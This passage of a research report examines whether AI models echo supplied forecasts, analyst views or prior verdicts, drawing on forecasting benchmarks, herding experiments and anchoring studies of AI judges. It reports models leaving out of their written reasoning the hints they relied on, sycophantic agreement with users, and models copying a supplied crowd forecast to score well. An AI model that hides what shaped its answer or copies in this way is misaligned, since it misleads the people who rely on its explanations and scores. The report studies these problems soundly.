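4. Count how often its written reasoning in those cases mentions relying on the hint.

Some switches would have happened without the hint, so the count needs a correction for them.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether models mention the hints they use in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. One of the six kinds of hint was an answer attributed to a Stanford professor, so the experiment also tested whether models echo a third party. Across all six kinds, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 percent of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned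 it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions. These models date from early 2025, and later models may mention hints more or less often.

Huang and colleagues found that the supplied number appeared less often in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on questions where the anchoring was mild. They suggest that reasoning about other information dilutes the number's effect. A mention of the number may therefore be a useful warning sign, but a correlation across questions can't show how often the number influenced an answer without being mentioned.

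Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocon (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, looked for sentences in a model's written reasoning that commit it to agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion. They call these sentences "anchors" and identified them by comparing more than 200,000 alternative continuations of the reasoning of four small models. In these models, the written reasoning seems to help produce the agreement, not just justify it afterward.

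They also trained simple classifiers to recognize those sentences from the model's internal activity, with a balanced accuracy of 74 to 85 percent, where guessing would give 50. Such a detector doesn't rely on what the model reports about itself, but it would raise many false alarms. If one sentence in ten committed the model to agreement, and the detector correctly classified about 80 percent of each kind of sentence, fewer than a third of the sentences it flagged would be real cases.

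#### What a reader can learn from an explanation

If a model doesn't mention what influenced its answer, a reader can't tell from its explanation whether it judged independently. Suppose the analyst's rating decides half of a model's stock ratings, and the model admits this in 25 percent of those cases and never claims the analyst's influence falsely. When an explanation doesn't mention the analyst, the chance that the rating is an echo falls only from 50 percent to 43 percent.

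An explanation that mentions the analyst is more candid, but it doesn't show that the model gave the analyst the right weight. In the earnings example, where the consensus was $2.00 and the best answer was $2.08, a model could write that it had "taken the consensus into account" and then answer $2.30, $2.08 or $2.00. The statement would be true in all three cases, although $2.30 gives the consensus too little weight and $2.00 ignores the model's own evidence. Even a stated weight needs checking, since a model might describe moving three quarters of the way to the consensus as a small adjustment. Hint experiments don't measure how often a model credits a source that had no effect on its answer, because they count admissions only where the answer changed.

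## Do AI forecasters add information to a crowd forecast they can see?

Some AI forecasters probably do add information, but a good score isn't enough to show it, because a system that can see the crowd's forecast can score well by repeating it. Forecasting is still the cleanest setting in which to test for echoing. A question such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates by March gets a definite answer by a known date. Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, record their prices, so the tester knows what the consensus was when the model answered. The tester can also calculate what the model would have scored on the same questions by only repeating the consensus.

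### The score of a copy

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that gives AI systems 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are *dataset questions*, which software generates from sources such as economic statistics and Wikipedia. The other half are *market questions* from platforms where people bet on or forecast events, including Polymarket and Metaculus. The organizers record the crowd's forecast for each market question when they build the question set, typically ten days before answers are due. Models on the Tournament leaderboard get this forecast in their prompts, unlike those on the Baseline leaderboard.

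In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that several models copied the crowd forecast they were given. GPT-4.5 outperformed the other models, including several newer ones, on market questions. Its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the supplied values and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, gives the score of such a copy on the *Brier Index*, a scale that the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* introduced the same year:

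Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score).

A perfect forecaster scores 100 on the index, and one who always answers 50 percent scores 50, because the square root of their Brier score of 0.25 is 0.5. On 200 market questions from autumn 2025, the crowd forecast alone scored 81.5, which corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.034.

Murphy compared that figure with the scores of four AI systems that all saw the crowd value. His own system scored 83.8, and one from the company Cassi scored 82.0. The other two each answered only half the questions. On the questions they answered, Grok 4.20 scored 79.5 and Foresight-32B scored 81.0, while copying the crowd would have scored 81.4 and 81.6 respectively. None of the four beat copying by more than chance could explain.

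The score for copying the crowd forecast depends on the questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of ForecastBench's data, puts it at 70.9 on the August 2026 live leaderboard, which used a different pool of questions and adjusted scores for difficulty. Of the 273 entries on that leaderboard, 204 scored no higher. ForecastBench also runs its own baseline models on identical questions with and without the crowd forecast. Their median index was 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50 percent, and 68.1 with it. Most of their gain over always answering 50 percent therefore came from the crowd forecast, but they would have scored higher still by copying it exactly.

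A system that beats the crowd forecast in its prompt may still be echoing the crowd, because the supplied forecast is out of date. On 3,175 resolved questions, the supplied forecast had a Brier score of 0.084, while the crowd forecast on the day the systems' answers were due scored 0.077 (lower is better). A system with web access could gain that difference by looking up the current crowd forecast.

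### Scoring the edge over the crowd

Paleka and colleagues argue that comparisons between AI systems and human crowds can be circular, since a system that finds the crowd's forecast can match the crowd by copying it. The problem is worst on unresolved questions, where some evaluations use the crowd's forecast as a stand-in for the truth, so a system that copies it gets a perfect score.

They propose that ambitious benchmarks measure a system's *edge* over the crowd, which on the Brier scale is the crowd's score minus the system's. A system that copies the crowd has an edge of zero however easy the questions are, so the tester no longer needs to hide the crowd's forecast. People who use forecasting platforms can likewise usually see the current crowd forecast and have an incentive to improve on it.

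Dominus measured the edge of 527 ForecastBench entrants and found that 442 did clearly worse than the crowd. None did clearly better after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because a few of 527 entrants would look good by luck. Cassi came closest, with an edge of 0.022, followed by the median of a group of superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records), with 0.017. Each would count as better than the crowd if tested alone, and others had singled them out before Dominus did the analysis, so their edges may well be real. The test was also somewhat harsh because it used the crowd value from the due date, which was more recent than the one in the prompt.

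The edge shows whether a system should replace the crowd, but a system with a negative edge may still improve the crowd's forecast. In the earlier example of independent errors, the model typically missed a company's earnings by 10 cents, while the consensus missed by 5, so the model's edge was negative. Giving the model a fifth of the weight still produced a better estimate than the consensus alone.

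### Letting the outcomes set the weights

A *combination regression* measures what a system adds. It finds the mixture of the system's forecast and the market price that would have come closest to the outcomes:

mixture = w × system's forecast + (1 − w) × market price.

If w is 0, the system's forecast adds no information to the market price, and if w is 1, the price adds none to the forecast.

For a blind forecast, w is the efficient weight h. For a forecast made with the price in view, w is h/k, where k is the weight the system gives its own judgment, because the forecast already contains some of the price. If the efficient weight is a fifth and the system gives its own judgment exactly a fifth, w is 1. The price still supplies four fifths of that forecast, so a w of 1 doesn't mean the price was useless. If the system copies the price on every question, the regression can't estimate w because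 the two forecasts are identical.

### The AIA Forecaster

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, ran this regression on a system they built at Bridgewater, an investment firm. Ten agents independently search the news and each estimate a probability. A supervising agent looks for disagreements among the ten and runs further searches to settle them. A final formula moves the result away from 50 percent, because language models tend to be too cautious.

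| Questions | Market price, Brier | AIA Forecaster, Brier | Mixture, Brier | Weight on AIA Forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 ForecastBench market questions | 0.097 | 0.075 | 0.079 | 0.87 |
| 1,610 questions from liquid markets | 0.111 | 0.126 | 0.106 | 0.33 |

Each question's mixture score uses weights fitted on the other questions. On the ForecastBench questions, the system scored 0.075 with the market price in its prompt and 0.085 without it, so seeing the price improved its forecast. Mixing the price into the 0.075 forecast afterward made it slightly worse. Alur and colleagues conclude that the price held no additional signal, but the system had already used what the price offered. The mixture weight is also uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 0.42 to 1, because there were so few questions. The version without the price still beat the market's 0.096, which is better evidence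 of independent skill.

The liquid markets were a harder test. They covered politics, economics and AI, and resolved in April and May 2025. The system was less accurate than the market price but still received a third of the weight, and the mixture's Brier score was about 4 percent lower than the market's. The earlier formula for overlapping errors accounts for this. The three scores imply a correlation of about 0.82 between the system's errors and the market's. With errors of these sizes, the system should get a positive weight as long as that correlation is below 0.94.

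The system's own judgment deserved a weight of at most a third, since any use of the price would have inflated the weight. The 1,610 questions are also weaker evidence than 1,610 independent ones would be, because Alur and colleagues asked about 322 markets on five dates each, and all five forecasts for a market share one outcome. Even so, the interval for the system's weight runs from 0.12 to 0.47, well above zero.

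Both tests were *backtests*, in which the AI forecasts events that have already happened and researchers try to keep later news out of its searches. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65 percent of search results leaked later information, and found that pessimistic corrections for these leaks barely changed the scores. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims that AI has matched superforecasters, still prefers live tournaments to backtests.

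A live test in August 2025 avoided the problem by having the system forecast open markets with the price left out of its prompt and the main prediction market sites blocked. On the 64 markets that closed within days, the system scored 0.100 and the market scored 0.111. That is too few markets to show which was better, but copying doesn't easily explain the system's accuracy.

### Telling the model to start from the price

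A simpler approach is to give a model the market price and instructions for using it. *Forecasting Future Language* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) calls this *market-conditioned prompting* and applies it to markets on whether a company will say a particular word, such as "tariff", in its next earnings call. GPT-5.1 received the transcript of the previous call, recent news and the market price from a week before the call being forecast. Its instructions were to decide whether the price was too high, too low or fair, and to lean toward the price when uncertain.

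| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 with transcript and news, no price | 0.1991 |
| The same, with the price added as plain text | 0.1674 |
| Market-conditioned prompting | 0.1470 |
| Market price alone | 0.1402 |
| 70 percent market price, 30 percent market-conditioned prompting | 0.1392 |

The instruction helped a good deal, but the model would still have done better by copying the price. Only the mixture beat the market, by 0.0010, or about 0.7 percent. (The paper's text once gives the market's score as 0.1441, which would make the gain look five times as large, but its tables consistently give 0.1402.)

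This gain could easily be due to chance. Kim and colleagues report no margin of error, but it can be roughly estimated from their scores, which imply that the prompted forecasts typically differed from the price by about 12 percentage points. If the 856 markets were independent, the standard error of the gain would be about 0.0009, nearly as large as the gain itself, and a mixture with no real advantage would do this well about one time in seven. The true standard error is probably larger, because the markets came from only 70 earnings calls and words in the same call tend to occur together.

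There is slightly better evidence that the model's forecasts contained information missing from the market price. If its departures from the price had been pure noise, the mixture should have scored about 0.0013 worse than the market instead of slightly better. But the scores imply that the best weight on the model's forecast was about 0.27, so it moved nearly four times as far from the price as it should have. GPT-5.1 was anti-herding by the definition used for stock analysts, even though it was told to lean toward the market.

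Kim and colleagues suggest that the model does best when the market price is near 50 percent. They looked at the 70 markets where the model's forecast and the price fell on opposite sides of 50 percent, and the price was closer to the outcome in 42. The model was closer in 17 of the 30 markets priced between 50 and 60 percent, but coin flips would have an almost 30 percent chance of doing at least that well. When the price was above 70 percent, the model was closer in only one of 14 markets.

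### Standings in late 2026

The best systems that can see human forecasts are now about level with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, ranked Cassi's system first overall but found no statistically clear difference between it and the superforecasters. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically too close to the superforecasters to tell apart. Cassi's was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. In August, its index on those questions was 76.6, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 70.9 for copying the supplied price.

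The superforecasters had also seen the market price, so that comparison is fair in one respect. But they made their forecasts in July 2024, on different questions, and the ranking depends on a statistical adjustment for these differences. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in fall 2026. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported an index of 80.3 for the superforecasters on market questions and 75.8 for the nearest AI system. The superforecasters' index then fell almost five points in four months, although their forecasts hadn't changed, because the questions had become harder.

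Metaculus runs a separate contest between professional forecasters and AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 1, 2026) reported that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. AI agents also held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup in August, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* by de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company. Neither ranking shows how much the AI systems relied on human forecasts they may have found while searching.

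ForecastBench's dataset questions better show what AI systems can do alone, because they come with no crowd forecast to copy. AI systems matched the superforecasters on these questions in May 2026, and 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard by July. The Forecasting Research Institute cautions that forecasters can do well on these questions by looking up data and working out how often similar events have happened, which suits language models. Market questions more often concern one-off events that call for judgment.

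Models with neither a crowd forecast nor web search do much worse. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) compared 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with prices on the prediction market Manifold. For a fair comparison, it used the market price on the date each model's training data ended. The models were still substantially less accurate than the market. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) gave models only the text of Polymarket questions. On questions that resolved after June 2025, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Using the overall share of "yes" outcomes as the forecast for every question would have scored about 0.216.

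Those results mostly show how much forecasting depends on recent news. In a live test, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.361 without search, which is worse than always answering 50 percent, and 0.100 with search. The fairest test of a system's own judgment therefore lets it search for news but blocks human forecasts. Few such tests exist, and none of them used the strongest models of late 2026.

Showing a system the crowd forecast raises its score but makes the score less informative about the system. The crowd forecast improved the scores of ForecastBench's baseline models in 29 of 30 paired runs, by a median of about 16 index points. A model that scores 51.5 without the crowd forecast knew little about the questions, but one that scores 68 with it could have known a good deal and used the crowd forecast badly, or known nothing and copied it imperfectly.

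## Do several AI advisors amount to several opinions?

Several AI advisors usually amount to more than one opinion, but far fewer opinions than there are advisors. Their errors can overlap because they all saw the same supplied estimate, or because their developers used similar data and methods. If the data and methods are similar enough, withholding the estimate gains almost nothing.

### Twenty advisors with similar training

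Suppose the 20 advisors from the earlier example each err by 10 cents working blind, and a consensus errs by 5 cents. This time the advisors' errors have a correlation of 0.7 with each other, but still none with the consensus error. The average of their blind answers has a variance of 100 × (0.7 + 0.3/20) = 71.5, or an error of about 8.5 cents. Adding the consensus afterward, with about three quarters of the weight, reduces the error to 4.3 cents.

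If each advisor instead sees the consensus and gives its own evidence a weight of 0.2, the average has a variance of 0.04 × 71.5 + 0.64 × 25 = 18.9, so its typical error is about 4.3 cents.

| Correlation between advisors' own errors | Error of blind average | Blind average with consensus added | Average of deferring answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 cents | 2.0 cents | 4.0 cents |
| 0.1 | 3.8 cents | 3.0 cents | 4.1 cents |
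| 0.4 | 6.6 cents | 4.0 cents | 4.2 cents |
| 0.7 | 8.5 cents | 4.3 cents | 4.3 cents |
| 1 | 10.0 cents | 4.5 cents | 4.5 cents |

Hiding the consensus from AI advisors helps only if the advisors differ. It cuts the error by half when they are independent, but by only about 5% when the correlation between them is 0.4. A client who collects blind answers from similar advisors and forgets to combine them with the consensus does much worse than one who copies the consensus.

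When advisors defer to a supplied consensus, a client also can't tell from their answers why they agree. The errors in those answers have a correlation of 0.8 if the advisors are otherwise independent and 0.94 if the advisors' own errors correlate at 0.7. Both figures look like near-total agreement, so the client needs answers given without seeing the consensus to find out whether the advisors differ.

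A correlation of 0.7 is realistic for copies of one model. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, which makes ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Their market was right 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.2 percent for a single copy, and 40 copies did no better than ten. The copies could see the market price, which could have made their errors more alike, but in separate runs of four small models, the average correlation between copies of the same model was similar, at 0.68. Between different models it was 0.40, which would make ten advisors equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

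Begin and colleagues attribute the similarity among AI advisors to training on human preferences. In one family of open models, that stage raised the correlation between copies of the same model from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. Consulting a second copy therefore adds little independent opinion. These figures don't show that preference training also makes different developers' models more alike.

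### Similar reactions to the same information

Similar advisors may also react in the same way to what they read. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied a stock's fair value, its recent price movements and analysts' views of it. They removed the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between price and fair value, then measured how closely the remainders correlated between models. The correlation was higher between more capable models, whether or not they came from the same company. But the remainders include each model's response to the analysts, so some of the correlation reflects shared reactions rather than shared mistakes. Seven models also make only 21 overlapping pairs, too few to establish much about capability.

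Ross and colleagues then simulated markets in which copies of one model traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The more model traders there were, the more closely the price followed the stock's fair value. In another version, every model trader received eight comments each round, all asserting that the displayed fair value was 25 to 30 percent too high. When all the traders were models, the price was five to seven times as far from fair value as with random traders alone. Only 42 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders pushed the price toward fair value, compared with 100 percent when the comments were generic and mixed.

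The comments also told the models to trade on the lower value, so some of the effect may come from following that instruction. Still, adding traders couldn't cancel the error, because they had all read the same comments. The table of 20 advisors assumes that the supplied consensus is good. If it is badly wrong and the advisors trust it, withholding it helps no matter how similar they are.

Similar advice can do more harm when the clients compete with each other. In *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026), 11 agents repeatedly chose between two sides, and the less crowded side won. A single agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than the other ten, which ran the weaker Flash-Lite. When six agents ran the stronger model, they did worse than the other five. The pilot was small and noisy, but the reversal is what one would expect if the six tended to choose the same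 side.

### How often different models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. This excludes cases where accurate models agree because they are both right.

| Data | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
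|---|---|---|
| 349 models, 12,032 questions | 42% | 13% |
| 71 models, 14,042 questions | 60% | 33% |

Choosing models from different companies does little to make their opinions independent. In the second dataset, sharing a developer raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points, while agreement rose by more than 13 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. The models a client would most want to consult therefore agree the most. One model from Google and one from Writer, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both missed.

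The comparison with random answers exaggerates the overlap somewhat. Multiple-choice questions often include one especially tempting wrong option, which would attract unrelated people too.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of résumés and job descriptions, then simulated 20 employers. Each employer ranked applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3 percent if the employers had ranked applicants at random. Some of that difference is legitimate, since good judges should agree about weak applicants, but an applicant turned down by one model has fewer second chances than one would expect from the number of employers.

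*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* compares panels of AI models with panels of people. In one task, nine models from seven developers classified whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and their majority answer counted as correct. Across this and two similar tasks, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges, while panels of ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8. When all nine models agreed on the first task, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

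However, the human panels have an unfair advantage. These simulated panels draw labels at random from the same hundred people whose majority defines the truth. Most of the models can therefore be wrong at once, but most of those people can't, because whatever most of them say counts as correct. The true gap between people and models is probably smaller than measured.

A record of past answers can show which advisors improve a combined forecast. Douven fitted weights for 15 models on 160 older forecasting questions and tested them on 94 newer ones. Models whose errors overlapped less with the others' tended to get larger weights, while a model's own accuracy hardly affected its weight. Weighting improved the Brier score from 0.313 for a plain average to 0.241. Always answering 50 percent would have scored 0.25, so much of the gain may have come from making the forecasts less extreme. But the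 weighted forecast gave a true statement a higher probability than a false one about 63 percent of the time, while the plain average did no better than chance. The models' disagreements therefore contained some information.

### Why yes-or-no forecasts exaggerate the overlap

Spiro's average error correlation of 0.77 between three models, mentioned earlier, seems to show even greater overlap. The three pairs ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. The models probably remembered the outcomes of 154 of the 568 Metaculus questions, but the average was still 0.78 without those questions. Spiro concludes that the three models act like a single oracle with noise and puts their effective number at about 1.3, although the standard formula gives 1.2.

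But two forecasters with nothing in common can have almost the same error correlation. Suppose half of all questions resolve "yes", and each forecaster collects separate evidence that points to the right outcome three times in four. Each answers 75 percent when their evidence favors "yes" and 25 percent when it favors "no", so both are perfectly calibrated.

1. If the outcome is "yes", coded as 1, a forecaster's error is −0.25 three quarters of the time and −0.75 otherwise. The average is −0.375.
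2. If the outcome is "no", the signs reverse, and the average error is +0.375.
3. The outcome therefore pushes both forecasters' errors in the same direction. This shared part has a variance of 0.375², or about 0.14.
4. Each forecaster's total error variance is about 0.19, so the correlation is 0.14/0.19, or 0.75 before rounding.

These forecasters' Brier score of 0.19 is also close to the models' scores of 0.16 to 0.18. So an error correlation near 0.77 is roughly what one might see from separate, equally accurate forecasters who share only the outcome they are predicting.

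The effective-number formula is also misleading here. It would count 21 such forecasters as 1.3, yet a majority vote among them would be right 99.4 percent of the time. The formula measures the gain from taking a plain average, and averaging probabilities is a poor way to combine separate evidence about a yes-or-no question. When the answer is "yes", the average of these forecasts stays around 62.5 percent no matter how many forecasters there are.

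The 0.77 should therefore be compared with the figure for people of similar accuracy answering the same questions. Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human crowds, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions and is implausibly low for forecasts of this kind. The combined Metaculus forecast scored 0.084. Even if individual forecasters were that accurate and well calibrated, and their forecasts had nothing in common except the outcome, their errors would have a correlation of at least 0.34.

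All three models leaned toward "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points, which is better evidence of a shared mistake. Luck in how the 568 questions turned out would typically account for less than 2 points.

#### Three models that nearly always recommend buying

*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026), a November study of live calls on stocks, has a similar problem. Zhang collected daily buy and sell calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly in technology, between February and November. All three made a call on the same stock on the same day 189 times. In these cases, all three recommended buying 97.0 percent of the time in calm markets and 95.6 percent of the time after the market had fallen.

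Zhang counted a call as right if the stock moved in the predicted direction over about a month of trading. The three models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, so together they were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority vote was right 59.9 percent of the time, about the same as a single model. The majority vote of three independent voters with the same average accuracy would have been right 64.9 percent of the time.

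Zhang's correlation figure doesn't show that the models reasoned alike. Identical recommendations are right or wrong together, so models that almost always recommend buying will have highly correlated errors however they reason. Suppose three sources look at no data, each independently recommends buying at random 99 percent of the time, and 60 percent of the stocks rise. All three will recommend buying in 97 percent of cases, and their errors will have a correlation of 0.96.

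For an investor, a second and third "buy" adds little when the models almost always recommend buying. In calm markets, unanimous buy calls were right 61.9 percent of the time, while 53.2 percent of all stock-days in the sample were followed by a rise. The comparison may also overstate how often the models agree, because "hold" didn't count as a call and any day on which a model recommended holding was excluded. DeepSeek recommended selling in 27.5 percent of all its calls.

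### Have the models' errors spread to people?

People who consult the same few models could start making the same mistakes. Spiro tested for this by comparing the Metaculus community's forecasts on 179 questions just before November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, with its forecasts on the same questions the following February. The community tended to move toward the forecasts that the three models later gave, with a correlation of 0.20.

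Such a shift could also mean that people and models were both getting closer to the truth. Once Spiro controlled for the outcome, the community had moved only about 2 percent of the way to the models' forecasts, which could easily be chance. The 95 percent interval runs from 3 percent in the opposite direction to 7 percent toward the models. The test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size, so it can't rule out a small influence.

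It was also an unlikely place to find one, because the community was far more accurate than any of the models and had little reason to defer to them. The models were 2025 versions, used to approximate what ChatGPT would have answered in early 2023.

Spiro also asked whether models had learned their biases from people. Before ChatGPT, models and the community overestimated most on largely the same topics, with a correlation of 0.87. Such learning is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak because there were only five topics and the shared outcomes could again have created some of the resemblance. On technology, both overestimated the chance of "yes" by 25 points, but the community's figure came from 16 questions, so a few surprising outcomes could have pushed both errors in the same direction.

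### Cascades among language models

When models can see each other's choices, they may start an information cascade and create a consensus that nobody supplied. In October 2026, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues tested for this in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* by adapting Music Lab, an experiment with human participants.

In the original experiment, which Salganik, Dodds and Watts published in 2006, people sampled 48 songs by unknown bands and chose which to download. Some could see how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided these participants into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts, so the same song could become a hit in one and fail in another.

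The new experiment used 13 models and 168,480 agents. Each agent was a fresh run of a model with an assigned age, gender, country and taste in music, and it acted once:

1. The agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs and picked four.
2. It read the lyrics of those four and decided whether to recommend each one.
3. Each recommendation raised that song's count by one before the next agent's turn.

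For each model, the 1,440 agents in one world did not see the counts. Agents in eight worlds of 720 agents saw the counts beside titles in random order, which Hashemi and colleagues call weak influence. In another eight worlds, agents saw the most recommended songs first, which they call strong influence.

They used the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* to measure how much the counts changed the group's choices. It is the sum over all songs of p × log(p/q), where p is a song's share of recommendations when agents saw the counts and q is its share when they didn't. The divergence is zero if the counts didn't change the shares. With only two songs, a change from equal shares to 80 and 20 percent would give about 0.19.

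The models' average divergence was about nine times the human level under weak influence and four times under strong influence. The ratio fell because people's divergence rose more steeply than the models' when the list put popular songs first. People also tend to pick whatever is at the top of a list, while most of the models showed little of this tendency.

#### Which models were steadier

Models without reasoning diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. Under strong influence, GPT-5 diverged about as far as people did, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, diverged more than eight times as far as people. Every reasoning model except GPT-5 nano diverged less than every non-reasoning model under strong influence. More capable models generally diverged less, but most of them were also reasoning models, so the experiment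 can't separate the effects of capability and reasoning.

The counts also made success less predictable. Two random halves of the same model's agents gave each song nearly the same share of recommendations when they couldn't see the counts, but a song's share varied widely between worlds when agents could see them. It varied more than twice as much for non-reasoning models as for people. In all 13 models under strong influence, and 12 under weak influence, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted later popularity better than the choices of agents who saw no counts.

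Comparing worlds helps separate a cascade from a model's own bias. If every copy of a model favors songs about stars, those songs should do well even where agents see no counts. A song that becomes a hit in only one world probably succeeded because of early luck.

#### Do the cascades correct themselves?

Hashemi and colleagues compared the songs' popularity in each half of the experiment with the ranking from the world without counts. Among people, popularity matched that ranking more closely in the second half in 15 of 16 worlds. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from about 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Among models, the correlation rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. A longer experiment might still have produced a correction among the models.

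Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge several limits to the comparison with people. People listened to recordings and chose how many songs to sample, while agents read lyrics and always assessed four. People downloaded songs for themselves, while agents recommended them to others. Under weak influence, people saw the songs in a grid and agents saw a list. The researchers therefore treat the human results as a qualitative benchmark and call for a matched experiment with people. When they let agents pick 12 songs instead of four, the divergence shrank, but the main differences between models remained. They also note that each population used only one model and that agents had no incentive to be accurate.

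Songs have no correct ranking either, so the experiment can't show that the agents deferred too much. An agent choosing from 48 unfamiliar titles knows almost nothing about the songs, so recommendations from earlier agents who had read the lyrics are useful evidence.

Agents with evidence of their own may behave differently. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic experiments on investor herding and found that models relied mainly on their private information, and did so more than people. Some changes to the setup could still make them herd. This is compatible with the song results, since agents that had seen only a title had little private information.

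Herding also depends on how the agents learn of others' choices. According to *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), herding shrank, and in some setups vanished, when models had to infer others' opinions from a round-table discussion instead of reading a tally. The paper attributes this to models recognizing a tally as part of a classic psychology experiment. But real recommendation systems do display tallies, so the song experiment remains relevant to them.

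Testers may be able to anticipate a cascade without running thousands of agents. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated social networks in which each agent decided whether to share a post after seeing how many of the accounts it followed had done so. A single agent's responses predicted whether a post would spread through the whole network, but only if the test reproduced the social setting in which the agent would act.

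## What happens when AI checks work that already carries a verdict?

Reviewers often see a verdict before they start checking. The prompt for an AI judge, a language model that grades other models' work, may include an earlier judge's score. A code reviewer may read that a change already passed a security scan, and a second doctor may read the first one's diagnosis. Someone who asks a chatbot whether another chatbot's conclusion is right also supplies a verdict. In each case, the second opinion is worth less if it echoes the first.

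### What a second approval is worth

Suppose a reviewer approves sound work 90 percent of the time and flawed work 20 percent of the time. One approval multiplies the odds that the work is sound by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. If half of all submissions are sound, an approval raises the chance that a submission is sound from 50 to 82 percent. A second approval, from an equally accurate reviewer who works independently, multiplies the odds by 4.5 again and raises the chance to 95 percent.

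Now suppose the second reviewer sees the first verdict, repeats it half the time, and judges for herself otherwise. After a first approval:

1. She approves sound work with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95.
2. She approves flawed work with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.
3. Her approval therefore multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.6, or about 1.6.

| Second reviewer | Flawed work approved twice | Sound work approved twice | Chance that twice-approved work is sound |
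|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4% | 81% | 95% |
| Repeats the first verdict half the time | 12% | 85.5% | 88% |
| Always repeats the first verdict | 20% | 90% | 82% |

If the second reviewer rejects work that the first approved, she must have judged it herself. Her rejection therefore divides the odds that the work is good by 8, as an independent reviewer's would, but she disagrees half as often as an independent reviewer.

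### Judges shown an earlier score

Systems that revise a text until it passes often include the last score in the next judge's prompt. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5 under three conditions. The prompt either gave no history, described the text as a revision, or described it as a revision and added an attempt number and a prior score. The prior score was random but always below the pass mark of 4.

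Across 192,000 calls, seven of the eight models gave lower grades on average with the full history than with none. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.71 points, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 points and its pass rate by 14 percentage points, while Llama 3.1 8B's results hardly changed. The average drop was about 0.3 points for summaries, factual answers and creative writing, but 0.05 for code reviews.

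The size of the prior score sometimes made no difference. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's grades dropped from 5 to between 4 and 5, whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. A judge that treated the score as evidence should react more strongly to a 1.0, so GPT-4.1 may have responded only to being told that the text had failed. On one summary, however, its grade rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the prior score.

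Kapetanovic and colleagues also used 441 real cases from a system that checks messaging campaigns against content rules. People had sorted the cases into three categories, and an older classifier had mislabeled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6 percent of these mistakes when it didn't see the classifier's label, but only 11.3 percent when it did.

However, echoing was not the main reason these mistakes survived, because most would have survived a blind check too. GPT-4.1 chose the classifier's wrong label in 66 percent of the cases without seeing it and in 82 percent after seeing it.

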